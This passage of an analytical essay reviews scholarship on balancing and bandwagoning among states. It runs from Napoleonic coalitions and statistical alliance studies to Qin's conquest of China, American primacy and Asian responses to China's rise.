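|---|---|---|
| Britain inactive: state stays out | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Britain inactive: state joins | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Britain active: state stays out | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Britain active: state joins | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |

France does better by threatening in every row. A threatened state therefore stays out when Britain is inactive, because it prefers 2 to 1, and joins when Britain is active, because it prefers 4 to 1. Whiteneck chose these rankings to match his reading of the history, so the game clarifies his argument but doesn't test it. The game also shows a problem for any leader who hopes to win acceptance by offering rewards. Once the other state has agreed to stay out, France still ranks a threat above a reward, so it has no reason to keep its word unless it cares about its reputation for future bargains.

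Britain also paid its allies. Its subsidies rose from £9.5 million in 1793–1802 to £23.25 million in 1803–12, and Whiteneck credits them with bringing Austria back into the fighting. This makes the distinction between costly balancing and profitable bandwagoning less clear, because states could also be paid to oppose France.

### Leaders who share their gains

Schweller's cases imply that a leader that shares its gains with other ambitious states, and leaves them secure, may never face a coalition strong enough to stop it. Hitler did this for a time, letting Italy, the Soviet Union, Hungary, Bulgaria and Japan profit from his advance, and by 1941 he dominated Europe. He then attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, "two World powers who asked only to be left alone", in the words of the historian A. J. P. Taylor.

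The policy is hard to sustain, partly because the gains have to be taken from someone. Bavaria grew by absorbing small German states, and a leader that runs out of small victims may start to target its partners. Rewards also strengthen partners that may later become enemies, as the Soviet Union did. Partners may also fight over the spoils. France and Spain agreed in 1500 to take Naples from its king, then quarrelled over it and began a series of wars that lasted, with breaks, for nearly sixty years.

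To avoid a coalition, the leader must above all be willing to stop expanding. In the earlier three-power illustration, the prospect of a second war was enough to turn the weakest power against the strongest. A wolf in Schweller's sense has unlimited aims, so it cannot honestly promise to stop. Leaders with limited ambitions are best placed to avoid a coalition, but other states may have trouble telling them from wolves in time.

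Britain may be a better example of successful sharing than any of the conquerors. Whiteneck argues that for fifty years before the wars it had attracted partners through trade agreements that lowered tariffs and gave merchants more rights. By 1786 the members of this trading community accounted for 54% of world trade and 73% of European trade. He sees the anti-French coalitions as long-term bandwagoning with Britain. Walt's theory offers another explanation. Britain was a sea power with no territorial ambitions on the continent, so it frightened its neighbours less than France did. Both explanations fit the coalitions, and trade figures alone cannot show which is right.

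### Schroeder's survey and the realist replies

Many states neither joined the strongest power nor resisted it. In 1994 the historian Paul Schroeder published a survey of 300 years of European politics and concluded that it did not support neorealism, the school of theory Waltz founded. Elman, Elman and Schroeder (1995) debated the survey in an exchange of letters, *History vs. Neo-realism*.

Schroeder found that threatened states often hid, for example by staying neutral. Others tried to transcend the conflict by seeking a settlement through law or shared institutions that would bind strong and weak states alike. In a crisis within the German Empire in 1785, some of the smallest states appealed to law and tried to form their own union because they could not stop Austria or Prussia by force.

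Schroeder also questioned the motives behind apparent balancing. William III of England made a deal with Louis XIV to divide the Spanish inheritance, and when England later went to war over it, Schroeder thought it was seeking colonies and trade. If he is right, a state can fight the strongest power for profit. Schweller classifies states by motive, so he would not count England as balancing in that case, though a researcher who records only who fought whom would.

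The political scientists Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman replied that Schroeder had mistaken Waltz's theory for the whole of neorealism. They argued that a state that hides, joins the winner or appeals to law is still looking after itself, so all these policies are forms of self-help. Only a state that cared as much about others' security as about its own would contradict the assumption of self-help. They added that Robert Gilpin, another realist, expected long periods of hegemony in which weaker states see no point in resisting, and that Waltz himself expected some failures to balance.

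The Elmans nevertheless called Schroeder's evidence important and conceded that it was a problem for Waltz's claim that states tend to balance. They wanted to keep the theory until someone produced a better one. They suggested limiting it to the conditions in which it works or amending it, for instance by accepting Schweller's premise that some states care more about what they covet than about what they have.

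Schroeder answered that the Elmans had made neorealism impossible to refute and therefore useless to historians, comparing it to "the night in which all cows are black". His argument is the stronger one about neorealism in general, because a theory equally compatible with states resisting, joining or hiding from a rising power cannot predict which they will do. The Elmans are right that exceptions do not refute a claim about what states usually do. But Waltz never specified how common balancing should be, as Elman and colleagues record, so the two sides had not agreed on how many exceptions would count against him.

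Schweller's *New Realist Research on Alliances* (1997) defended Waltz's balancing claim against Vasquez's charge of degeneration. It argued that the new research did not disconfirm the claim, and had mostly added features of individual states to turn Waltz's theory of international politics into a theory of foreign policy. This position is milder than that of Schweller's 1994 article, which said it was simply not true that every state's first concern is security.

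Waltz's and Schweller's positions are compatible if Waltz's claim concerns only the eventual outcome. A theory of foreign policy also has to predict which states will join a rising power, and Schweller predicts that dissatisfied states will. A researcher could test this by listing the territorial claims that states held before the rising power made any offers, then checking whether states with claims joined it more often than satisfied states of similar strength and location.

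## Statistical tests of alliances since 1495

Walt and Schweller disagree about how common balancing is partly because each chose cases that suited his question. A statistical study sets its rules for choosing cases in advance and counts every case that meets them. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson ran the tests that cover the longest period, examining great-power alliances over five centuries. Their data begin in 1495, when Venice, Milan, the Pope, Spain and Maximilian of Habsburg formed a league against Charles VIII of France, who had invaded Italy the year before.

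### The leading land power in Europe

In 2005 Levy and Thompson asked whether Europe's great powers tend to combine against the strongest land power among them. They measured land power mainly by the size of armies, so the leader's share of the great powers' troops shows how close it was to dominating the continent. They looked for alliances that other great powers formed against it.

Levy and Thompson (2007) report in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that great powers systematically formed balancing coalitions against land powers that approached hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker states that were still the continent's leading land power.

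The measured rate of balancing depends on which periods are counted. In an invented example, five centuries are divided into 100 five-year periods. In 80 of them the leader is only slightly ahead, and a coalition forms in 8. In the other 20 the leader is close to hegemony, and a coalition forms in 12. A historian who counts every period finds balancing in 20% of them, while one who counts only the periods near hegemony finds it in 60%. Schroeder and Waltz could both be right about the periods they had in mind. Schroeder surveyed three centuries, during most of which no state was near hegemony, and found little balancing. Waltz listed only five rulers who sought dominance, and found a great deal.

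The finding supports a weaker version of Waltz's claim, because it suggests that governments act on the danger from a stronger state only once that danger is large. It also fits Walt's theory, because a state with most of the continent's troops has substantial offensive capability as well as aggregate power.

Army size is an imperfect measure of the danger because states enlarge their armies when they go to war. France had far more men under arms in 1812 than it would have had in peacetime, partly because it had been fighting coalitions for twenty years. Large armies and opposing coalitions may therefore be associated partly because coalitions lead the states they oppose to enlarge their armies. To rule this out, a researcher has to measure the leader's share before the coalition forms.

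### The leading sea power

*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compared Europe with the global maritime system, where the leader is the state with the strongest navy. Coalitions against the leader were frequent in Europe but much less frequent at sea. When naval power was more concentrated, opposing coalitions were fewer and smaller, the reverse of what balance-of-power theory would predict. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

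They conclude that balance-of-power theory applies to Europe, and perhaps to other self-contained continental systems, but that scholars should not have expected it to apply to a sea power. On this view, the lack of a coalition against the United States after 1991 is not puzzling.

Coalitions sometimes formed against the leading sea power. France allied with Britain's rebellious American colonies in 1778, Spain joined France in the war in 1779, and by the end of 1780 Britain was also fighting the Dutch. The 2007 paper's statement that great powers "have not balanced" against dominant sea powers is therefore too strong, and the later wording, "much less frequent", is better.

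The two results for sea powers are also less independent than they look. Six great powers that have not allied with the leader can form 15 pairs against it, but if three of them join the leader, the rest can form only three. Anything that draws states to the leader will therefore reduce the number and size of opposing coalitions, even if the remaining states are still just as willing to resist.

### Territory and markets

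Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what armies and navies can do to other states. A large army can occupy territory, remove a government and impose a new social system. Sea powers keep smaller armies and have less reason to invade, so they seldom threaten the survival of another great power. In 1915 the British writer Norman Angell asked why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism". Levy and Thompson quote his answer that "'marinism' does not encroach on social and political freedom and militarism does".

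The leading sea power has usually also been the leading trading economy, as the Netherlands was in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States since. A leading sea power builds its navy mainly to protect and expand its trade, whereas a land power builds an army to protect its territory and possibly to gain more. Economic dominance rarely requires political control over other great powers. Other states may resent poor terms of trade or being shut out of distant markets, but Levy and Thompson think these grievances are minor compared with the fear of invasion.

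The leading sea power also keeps sea routes open and sets up rules for trade, which benefit other states even if they contribute nothing. Levy and Thompson give three reasons why a great power might ally with the leader: to get help against the dominant land power or an old rival, to gain economically from the system the leader has built, or to share in the spoils of a war it expects the leader to win. In Walt and Schweller's terms, the first is balancing against another state and the third is bandwagoning for profit, so a count of alliances with the leading sea power includes both.

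Whether an alliance counts as balancing can depend on which system is studied, as the Cold War shows. Britain and France allied with the United States, the leading sea power, because they feared the Soviet army. Their alliance counts as joining the leader in a study of the global system, but as balancing against the strongest land power in a study of Europe. It fits Levy and Thompson's theory either way, but we can infer little from it about what Britain and France would have done if there had been no Soviet Union.

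The theory makes an exception for other naval powers, because sea powers threaten one another more than they threaten land powers. France, Spain and the Netherlands all had large fleets and overseas colonies to protect, and they fought Britain in the war of 1778–83. Prussia and Austria had neither and stayed out of the war.

### Blagden's objections

In 2011, the political scientist David Blagden challenged the 2010 study. He argued that states may not have combined against Britain and the United States because sea separated both countries from the other great powers, making it hard for armies to cross in either direction. If so, trade and navies have little to do with the absence of opposing alliances.

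The Netherlands helps to separate the two explanations, because it led at sea without being an island. Louis XIV attacked it by land in 1672, which gives Blagden some support. But the case also fits Levy and Thompson's view that sea powers threaten each other, since Louis's ally England was the main Dutch naval rival. One country cannot settle the question, and few other leading sea powers had land borders. Portugal, an early leader at sea, did have one, and Philip II of Spain took its crown in 1580.

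Blagden has more trouble explaining why great powers allied with the leading sea power. Isolation by water gives others a reason to leave a state alone, but not, by itself, a reason to ally with it. Levy and Thompson can point to markets and protection as reasons to do so. A defender of Blagden could reply that isolation by water also makes a state a safe partner.

Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, gives another explanation for why the continent rarely united against Britain. A navy able to threaten an island is very expensive, and continental states usually cannot afford one because they have to defend themselves against each other. A strong alliance could overcome this problem, so the island state tries to prevent one by promising support to some states and threatening others with its enmity. Frendem calls this "divide and deter". If he is right, British diplomacy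 and quarrels on the continent partly explain the absence of coalitions against Britain, and that absence does not show that Europeans considered British power harmless.

Blagden also objected that the study leaves out arms build-ups. A state can resist a naval leader by building ships, as Germany did before 1914, and a count of alliances does not include this. There is good evidence that the omission matters. *Sea Power*, which uses data on more than two dozen navies in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, finds that naval strength is more concentrated than land power and that competition in naval arms intensifies periodically. It attributes both to the high fixed costs of naval warfare, which keep out states that cannot afford to compete, though the few that can may compete fiercely. Janzekovic's 2024 thesis on the early modern period also finds that people at the time measured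 sea power, applied the idea of a balance to it, and reacted when another state's sea power rose or fell.

Levy and Thompson can fairly answer that they asked whether states ally against the leader, and that arming is a different response. But then their finding shows only that great powers seldom formed alliances against the leading sea power, not that they seldom balanced against it. For some states, arming may be a substitute for alliances. Germany's only strong ally before 1914 was Austria-Hungary, which was of little use against the British fleet, so Germany's main way to balance against Britain was to build warships.

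Blagden's remaining point is that a weaker state may not need an ally if it can use mines, torpedo boats and submarines, which cost far less than battleships, to make its own coast too dangerous to approach. The standard data, which Thompson compiled with George Modelski, are poorly suited to detecting this. According to *Power at Sea*, they cover only the great powers, count only one or two types of ship in any period, and end in 1993. *Power at Sea* adds up the tonnage of all active warships for each country from 1865 to 2011. That is an improvement, but a battleship still counts for many times as much as a submarine, and mines and shore-based missiles are not counted.

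Military budgets could help to decide between Levy and Thompson's explanation and Blagden's. If states feel safe because the leader does not want their territory, as Levy and Thompson argue, they should spend little on coastal defences against it. If they feel safe because they can block a seaborne attack cheaply, as Blagden argues, they should buy such defences. Alliance records cannot help to decide, because both explanations predict few coalitions.

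### Alliances based on shared interests

Sweeney and Fritz (2004), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, argue that great powers seek allies with similar interests, and so may end up on the stronger side without having chosen it for its strength. Schweller instead emphasizes whether a state is content with the existing order. Two satisfied states can share interests, and so can two dissatisfied ones, as Germany and Italy did in the 1930s.

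States that choose allies by shared interests can appear to bandwagon even if they ignore power. Suppose six great powers of equal strength have divided into groups of four and two, and a seventh joins the group that contains its closest friend. If each of the six is equally likely to be that friend, the seventh will join the larger group two-thirds of the time. A researcher who expected an even split would report a strong tendency to bandwagon. The number of states that joined the stronger side is therefore informative only when compared with the number expected if states ignored power.

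But interests are hard to observe. Researchers often infer them from how similar two states' existing alliances are, assuming that states with the same allies have the same interests. Using that measure to explain new alliances is partly circular, because the old alliances may have been responses to a common threat. Britain and France had many of the same allies in 1955, and fear of the Soviet Union explains most of the overlap. Evidence from before an alliance, such as territorial claims or trade disputes, would give a fairer test of whether shared interests or shared threats lead states to ally.

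### Does threat predict alliances?

Most statistical work since has covered all states, not just the great powers. In *Threats at Home and Abroad*, Leeds and colleagues (2021) write that researchers have had trouble finding a consistent relationship between external threat and alliance formation. They suspected that earlier studies had overlooked threats from inside the state, and tested this on alliances formed between 1946 and 2009.

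They found that external threats led states to form defence pacts, which oblige members to help one another if attacked. Internal threats, which make civil war more likely, encouraged consultation pacts, under which members promise only to confer in a crisis. Where an internal conflict was especially likely to draw in other countries, governments also tended to sign neutrality or non-aggression pacts. A government facing rebels who might seek shelter across the border benefits from a neighbour's promise not to interfere.

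This result helps to explain the earlier confusion. A study that treats all treaties alike combines pacts prompted by foreign enemies with pacts prompted by rebels, and so understates the effect of both. The result also gives statistical support to Barnett and Levy's argument that rulers use alliances against domestic as well as foreign enemies. Walt's central claim holds for defence pacts, the treaties closest to what he meant by balancing, but many of the treaties states sign have another purpose.

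The tests are also hard to interpret because alliances can change the threat they respond to. If a state in danger finds a strong ally and its enemy backs down, a researcher who judges danger by whether fighting followed will record the state as safe and its alliance as unprovoked. The better alliances deter attacks, the weaker the measured link between threat and alliance will be.

Frendem argues that studies of great powers have also considered too few sources of threat. Most realist theories assume that a state faces one important danger, but a great power among several has to worry about its neighbours as well as a potential hegemon. Balancing against the hegemon takes troops away from other frontiers and gives hostile neighbours a chance to ally with the hegemon. Frendem therefore expects a state to balance when doing so leaves it reasonably safe from its neighbours and when joining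 the hegemon would make a bid for dominance likely. It expects the state to bandwagon in the opposite situation, and to mix the two strategies, which resembles hedging, when both are dangerous.

Frendem tested these ideas on European great powers from 1683 to 1913, with Austria as a leading example, and reports that they predict individual states' behaviour with great accuracy. The tests deserve some caution because the theory and the evidence come from the same few European powers. Still, the argument includes a factor that a single measure of concentration leaves out. Two states facing the same hegemon at the same distance may choose differently because one has a dangerous neighbour on its other side.

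Studies of great powers also reveal little about the small states that make up most of the world's countries. In *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis*, a statistical analysis of when small states join revisionist powers, Carter (2022) notes that these powers often draw strength from alliances with weak neighbours. Bavaria joined Napoleon and Hungary joined Hitler, but neither would count as a great power in Levy and Thompson's data. If weak states bandwagon more often than strong ones, as Walt expected, leaving them out raises the measured rate of balancing.

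### Few great powers and linked decisions

Five centuries of data contain few test cases, because Europe had only a handful of great powers at any time and few of them came close to hegemony. Each of the five rulers on Waltz's list faced an opposing coalition. Even if the true chance of a coalition in such cases were only 55%, there would be about a 5% chance that all five faced one. The record therefore makes a very low rate of balancing implausible, but it does not show that balancing is nearly certain.

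Adding more observations from the same struggles improves the precision of an estimate less than it seems to. Suppose a data set has 100 yearly observations from five struggles of twenty years each, and an opposing coalition exists in 60 of those years. If the years were independent, the margin of error on that 60 percent share would be about 10 percentage points. But a coalition that exists in one year will probably exist in the next. If any two years of the same struggle have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 observations carry about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 31 points.

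Governments' decisions also depend on each other's. One alliance may lead the neighbours of its members to form another, as the union of Egypt and Syria did in 1958. States may also imitate each other. *Following the Leader*, a book by the political scientist Raymond Kuo, finds that in any given year 75% of states pursue the same alliance strategy, with similar guarantees and arrangements for working together, although their circumstances differ widely. If states copy the prevailing kind of treaty, thirty similar pacts may not reflect thirty separate judgements about danger.

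Treaties are an imperfect record of who was on whose side. Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it stayed neutral in 1914 and joined their enemies in 1915. Britain's agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907 settled colonial disputes and contained no promise to fight, so a list of defence pacts would miss the most important case of balancing against Germany before the war.

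Kuo observes that some governments also keep their pacts secret when they expect resistance at home or abroad. In the published text of the Nazi–Soviet pact of 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union promised only not to attack each other, but a secret protocol divided Poland and much of the rest of eastern Europe between them. A researcher who had only the published text would have coded the Soviet Union as neutral.

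## Whole state systems, American primacy and China's rise

Most of the evidence in the debate about balancing came from modern Europe and the Cold War, but Waltz claimed that hegemony has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". In 2007 the political scientist William Wohlforth and eight co-authors tested that claim on state systems that existed before modern Europe or outside it.

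### Balance and hegemony outside Europe

The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), contains eight case studies. They cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek city-states and Persia in the fifth century BCE, the Greek kingdoms that faced Rome around 200 BCE, Rome's expansion, India from about 600 to 232 BCE, China from 656 to 221 BCE, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 CE, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900 CE.

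The editors treat a group of states as a system if each has to take the others' behaviour into account, and they call a system balanced if it has two or more leading powers. They define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy. It is a matter of degree, since a state may control a few of its neighbours or nearly all of them. When one state dominates most of a system, they class the whole system as hierarchical. By this rule, Rome dominated its system even though Parthia and the larger Germanic tribes stayed outside its control.

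They count a state as balancing only if it acts to check a potential hegemon of the whole system, by finding allies, arming, or copying the leader's methods. A government that joins the potential hegemon against a local rival counts as bandwagoning, even if it fears the rival more. Walt would code the same choice as balancing. Their stricter rule lowers the measured rate of balancing, but it suits the question, because an alliance with the strongest state cannot stop that state from dominating the system.

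Hegemony appeared repeatedly in the case studies, but eight chosen systems cannot show how often it occurs, so the researchers also used a larger data set. According to *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, the book surveys more than forty state systems over 7,500 years and finds that balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. (The total presumably combines the lifetimes of separate systems, since the first states appeared only about 5,000 years ago.) Most systems, with Europe as the exception, moved towards domination by one power, which sometimes lasted for centuries.

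Wohlforth and his co-authors wrote that one significant counterexample would refute a universal claim and that "eight such examples demolish it". They are right about the universal claim, but a weaker one, that threatened states usually try to balance, could still be true if their coalitions formed but lost. The case studies therefore examine what governments did as well as how each system ended.

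The researchers concluded that hegemony is likely if the rising power can govern what it conquers, so that each conquest adds to its strength, and no new great power enters the system from outside. The second condition repeatedly failed to hold in modern Europe, because Russia and later the United States came in from the edges to oppose whichever state was strongest at the centre.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

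For centuries, the states of ancient China behaved much as Waltz would expect. Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) dates the system from 656 BCE, when Qi led an alliance that checked Chu, a southern power. Jin checked Chu again in 632 BCE. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BCE but overreached, and its neighbour Yue conquered it in 473 BCE. Wei then tried to subjugate Zhao and Han, but Qi intervened and defeated it both times.

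Qin was a weaker state in the far west that lost strategic land along the Yellow River to Wei between 419 and 385 BCE. In 356 BCE its rulers began reforms modelled largely on Wei's. They removed the nobility from the administration and appointed officials on merit. They set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages that let the court reach individual households. They gave land to every registered man, taxed nearly everything he produced above subsistence, and introduced universal conscription. Victorious soldiers could earn land, honours and servants, while deserters faced torture or death.

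Waltz would call such reforms internal balancing. Hui prefers "self-strengthening" because Waltz's term assumes that a state arms only to defend itself. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BCE, or 7%. Between 356 and 221 BCE, it started 51 of 95, or 54%, and won 47 of them.

From the 330s BCE, diplomats promoted *hezong* among Qin's six main rivals, a policy of uniting the weaker states against domination. Qin answered with *lianheng*, a policy of dividing them. Herbert Butterfield and Martin Wight, two British scholars of international relations, argued that the ancient world had no balance-of-power system because it lacked the idea of one, but the Chinese had something very close to the idea and still failed to stop Qin.

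One reason is that the rivals were busy attacking each other. Twenty-seven of the 95 wars were among the six, and Qin often invaded a state whose army was already engaged elsewhere. Also, Qi was the leading power from 341 BCE and Qin caught up with it only in 288 BCE, so Qin was not the obvious danger at first. Qin then used the policy of uniting against the strongest state to target Qi, and an alliance devastated Qi in 284 BCE. The alliance balanced successfully against Qi, but it also removed the main obstacle to Qin.

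Qin also relied on deceit and bribery. In 312 BCE its king offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon an alliance with Qi. Chu's king accepted, but received only six *li*. He launched two badly planned campaigns in revenge and lost 600 *li* of his own territory. In 262 BCE Qin attacked Zhao, the last rival with a formidable army, but could not defeat it in two years of fighting. Qin then bribed officials at Zhao's court to have the commander dismissed, and won a crushing victory in 260 BCE. In 247 BCE an alliance under a general from Wei beat Qin. Qin paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved.

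Other states allied against Qin in only eight of its 51 wars of expansion. Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances, and the other three beat it without stopping its rise. By 257 BCE it held about half of the territory in the system. After its victories it killed many enemy soldiers so that the losers could not rebuild. From 236 BCE it moved quickly, combining invasions with bribes to prevent a last-minute coalition, and it conquered the six rival states one by one between 230 and 221 BCE. Because these states already had working administrations, Qin could turn them into prefectures of its own. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE, but the Han dynasty rebuilt the empire.

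Hui thinks Europe escaped this fate partly because its would-be hegemons were badly organized. French and Habsburg rulers hired expensive mercenaries, borrowed more than they could repay and sold public offices. They could often beat weaker neighbours but seldom win decisively or govern what they took. Revolutionary France introduced conscription, direct rule and promotion on merit, and by 1810 Napoleon was close to doing what Qin had done. But his methods were new and alarming, whereas Qin had improved on methods its rivals already used and so had looked less threatening for decades.

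Two systems are too few to separate this explanation from its competitors. Napoleon's opponents included Britain, which was protected by the Channel and could pay for one coalition after another, and Russia, which was too large for him to occupy. Qin's victims had no such partners. Still, Hui's evidence is a serious problem for Waltz, who had cited the Warring States of China as a system that worked like Europe's.

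The case also shows that findings depend heavily on the unit a researcher counts. A researcher who classified China decade by decade from 656 to 221 BCE would find it balanced most of the time, but one who recorded only how the system ended would find domination. If the count continued through later dynasties, nearly all the balanced decades would fall in the first few centuries.

### Underbalancing

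Qin's rivals recognized the danger long before their defeat but did little about it. Schweller calls this underbalancing, which occurs when a state fails to recognize a clear threat or responds too weakly to it. In a 2004 article and a book, *Unanswered Threats* (2006), he argued that the causes usually lie in domestic politics. His earlier work explained alignments by states' goals, while this theory concerns whether a state is united enough to pursue them.

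Schweller names four conditions for an effective response. Leaders have to agree that a danger exists and on how to meet it, and they cannot be so split into factions that they fear each other more than the foreign enemy. Society has to be cohesive enough to accept sacrifices, and the government secure enough to demand them. The first two conditions make a state willing to balance, and the last two make it able to. A state that meets all four behaves roughly as Waltz would predict, while one without them reacts late, half-heartedly or not at all.

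Reforms that strengthen a state also tend to hurt powerful people inside it, as Kaufman and colleagues point out, and those people have good reason to resist. Qin used bribes to exploit such divisions at the courts of Zhao and Wei.

France in the 1930s is one of Schweller's main cases. The French left and right disagreed about whether the chief danger was Germany, the Soviet Union or their domestic opponents, and some on the right said they would rather have Hitler than Léon Blum, the socialist prime minister. Schweller's account and Christensen and Snyder's both fit France's inaction in 1938. Christensen and Snyder's fits 1939 better, because France went to war once Britain had committed itself, even though its internal divisions had eased but not ended.

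Every country has some divisions, so researchers would have to measure them in advance, as they would threat or ambition. Another problem is that the word "underbalancing" implies that a better response was available. Late in Qin's wars, the states of Han and Wei were ceding land without fighting. Hui calls that policy self-defeating, but by then the six states together could no longer match Qin's strength, so even a united government might have decided that resistance was hopeless.

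### The security threshold

Any state that grows powerful enough may reach a point where others stop resisting it. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, argues that the effect of power on a state's security changes direction twice. Security here means the probability of survival, and power means capabilities relative to those of all other states. A weak state that gains power becomes safer at first, because it can deter rivals and recruit allies. Past a certain level, more power makes it less safe, because allies desert it and opponents mobilize. If it keeps growing, it reaches a second level where no state or group of states can defeat it, and the others have to bandwagon.

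Waltz had described the first turn in 1988, when he wrote that excessive weakness may invite an attack and excessive strength may lead other states to arm and combine. Fiammenghi added the second turn, and argued that three groups of scholars could each be right about a different part of the resulting curve. Offensive realists hold that a state should gather as much power as it can. Defensive realists reply that expansion often provokes enough resistance to be self-defeating. A third group, which includes Wohlforth, believes that a large concentration of power in one state keeps the system stable.

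The second threshold is hard to locate because it depends on how well the other states cooperate. Let *s* be the leader's share of all the power in the system, and let *f* be the fraction of the remaining power that will combine against it. The leader outweighs the coalition when *s* > *f*(1 − *s*), which means *s* > *f*/(1 + *f*). If everyone else combines, the leader needs more than half of the total power. It needs more than a third if half of the remaining power combines, and more than a fifth if a quarter does. Qin set its rivals against each other, which lowered the threshold while its own share of power was growing.

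The calculation should not be taken too literally, because leadership and luck still mattered. An alliance beat Qin in 247 BCE, ten years after Qin had acquired half of the system's territory.

Levy and Thompson found that coalitions form mainly when a land power approaches hegemony, which fits the middle of Fiammenghi's curve. European history offers no evidence on the final part, because no state got that far. Fiammenghi also assumes that internal balancing is relatively ineffective, so other states cannot catch up by building their own strength. That assumption is doubtful over long periods, since Qin rose from weakness by internal reform.

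A state in the dangerous middle of the curve has an obvious motive to get others to accept its growth. Fiammenghi considers whether a hegemon can avoid opposition by benefiting potential opponents, as Louis XIV and Napoleon did for a time.

### Why no coalition formed against the United States

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the United States without a rival of comparable strength. In 1993, the political scientist Christopher Layne predicted that other states would soon balance against the United States. He returned to the subject in 2006 to explain why they had not.

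Brooks and Wohlforth (2008), in *World Out of Balance*, gave an answer that resembles the final part of Fiammenghi's curve. They argued that balance-of-power theory explains how states prevent a hegemon from emerging, and does not imply that they will bring down an existing one. The American lead was so large that a coalition would have needed nearly all the other major powers, and each would have been tempted to leave the effort to the rest. Geography also hindered any challenger, because if China or Russia armed heavily enough to match the United States, it would alarm its neighbours, who could then turn to Washington for help.

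An article in *World Out of Balance* (2011), a journal issue on the book, accepted that powerful states showed little sign of trying to overturn American primacy. But it argued that they had few incentives to cooperate if the United States tried to redesign international institutions, as Brooks and Wohlforth had urged.

Other scholars thought that balancing had taken a new form. T. V. Paul and Robert Pape argued in 2005 that states were engaged in soft balancing, obstructing the leader through diplomacy and institutions without arming against it. According to *Restraining Great Powers* (2020), a review of a later book by Paul, the original argument was that norms against military expansion, strong international institutions and the size of the American lead all favoured this method. In the standard example, France, Germany and Russia opposed a United Nations resolution in 2003 that would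 have authorized the invasion of Iraq, but the United States invaded anyway.

Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander, whom Kaufman and colleagues quote, objected that soft balancing is "identical to traditional diplomatic friction". During the Cold War, when the Soviet Union still checked American power, France often obstructed American policy, and in 1966 it withdrew from NATO's military command. Its opposition to the Iraq war in 2003 is therefore weak evidence that it was responding to unbalanced power. To show soft balancing, a researcher would have to find governments opposing American policies that they would have accepted from a weaker country. Nexon was willing to count unconventional methods as balancing but advised against dividing them into hard and soft. He also said that even a broad definition of balancing could not protect balance-of-power theory from the evidence against it.

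Waltz thought balancing was only delayed, and Layne gave reasons to take that view seriously. He suggested that some states might be strengthening their economies first so they can compete militarily later. He also described "leash-slipping", in which states that do not expect the hegemon to attack them build up their forces so they can act without its permission. Either might lead to balancing. But nearly every government wants a richer economy whether or not there is a hegemon, so economic growth does not show that a state intends to balance unless there is also evidence of how its government plans to use the wealth.

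China supplied some of that evidence. From the 1990s it bought and built missiles, submarines and aircraft suited to keeping American forces away from Taiwan. This was internal balancing, but most other states did nothing similar. Fiammenghi notes that scholars disagree about such cases. If one state resists hard enough to restore an approximate balance while three stand aside, a balance has formed even though most states failed to balance.

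Scholars also disagree about whether unipolarity has ended. In 2023 Brooks and Wohlforth wrote that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar and would not soon become either. A reply published by the Cato Institute agreed that the United States was still the strongest country but called unipolarity "an artifact of the past". *Unipolarity is not over yet* (2024) disagreed with that view, using a new measure of sophisticated military capabilities. It found that the American share had fallen but that the United States was still by far the most powerful state, and that a bipolar world was possible. Some of these assessments give more weight to the size of an economy than others, so China can look like an equal in one and a distant second in another.

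Walt's theory suggests that few states balanced against the United States because few felt threatened by it. The United States was a distant sea power, the kind of leader that Levy and Thompson found seldom faces a coalition. Governments with more to fear behaved differently. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, when the American lead was close to its greatest, although Libya had given up its nuclear programme in 2003. If the size of the lead alone had determined how states reacted, a small and isolated state like North Korea should have been among the first to submit. Threat better explains which states resisted, while the size of the American lead helps explain why they could not assemble a coalition.

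The Oxford University Press post argues that even overwhelming strength has seldom kept a state dominant without legitimacy, common institutions and the restraint to stop expanding. It suggests that an American government unwilling to pay for institutions such as NATO may be ending its own primacy. Its model of restraint is imperial China, whose rulers, with a few exceptions, did not conquer Korea, Japan or Vietnam and managed relations with them through ceremonies and exchanges of gifts for tribute.

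### How Asian states have responded to China

If that older order still shaped expectations in Asia, China's neighbours might accept Chinese leadership again as China grew. Some have moved closer to Beijing since 2023, some have armed against it, and many have done some of both.

China's neighbours have not reacted uniformly in their military spending. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China's spending rose by 7% in 2024 to an estimated $314 billion, half of the total for Asia and Oceania. Japan's rose by 21% to $55.3 billion, its largest annual increase since 1952. India's rose by only 1.6% and Taiwan's by 1.8%. In October 2025 Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, brought forward by two years a target of spending 2% of national income on defence.

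Taiwan faces the most direct threat and has had more trouble agreeing on a response. In November 2025 its president, Lai Ching-te, proposed an extra $40 billion for defence over eight years. The opposition parties, which together controlled the legislature, kept the bill off the agenda in December and January 2026. This resembles the divided leadership in Schweller's account of underbalancing. But the opposition said it wanted more detail about the spending, and a dispute about oversight does not prove that the opposition parties saw no danger.

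The Philippines turned away from the United States and then back toward it. In 2016 President Rodrigo Duterte announced in Beijing a "separation" from the United States. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., gave American forces access to four more bases in 2023, after repeated confrontations with Chinese ships in the South China Sea. In September 2025 an agreement took effect that makes it easier for Japanese and Philippine troops to operate in each other's countries. Cambodia, by contrast, has moved closer to China. In April 2025 the two countries opened a joint training centre at Ream, a Cambodian naval base that China had paid to expand.

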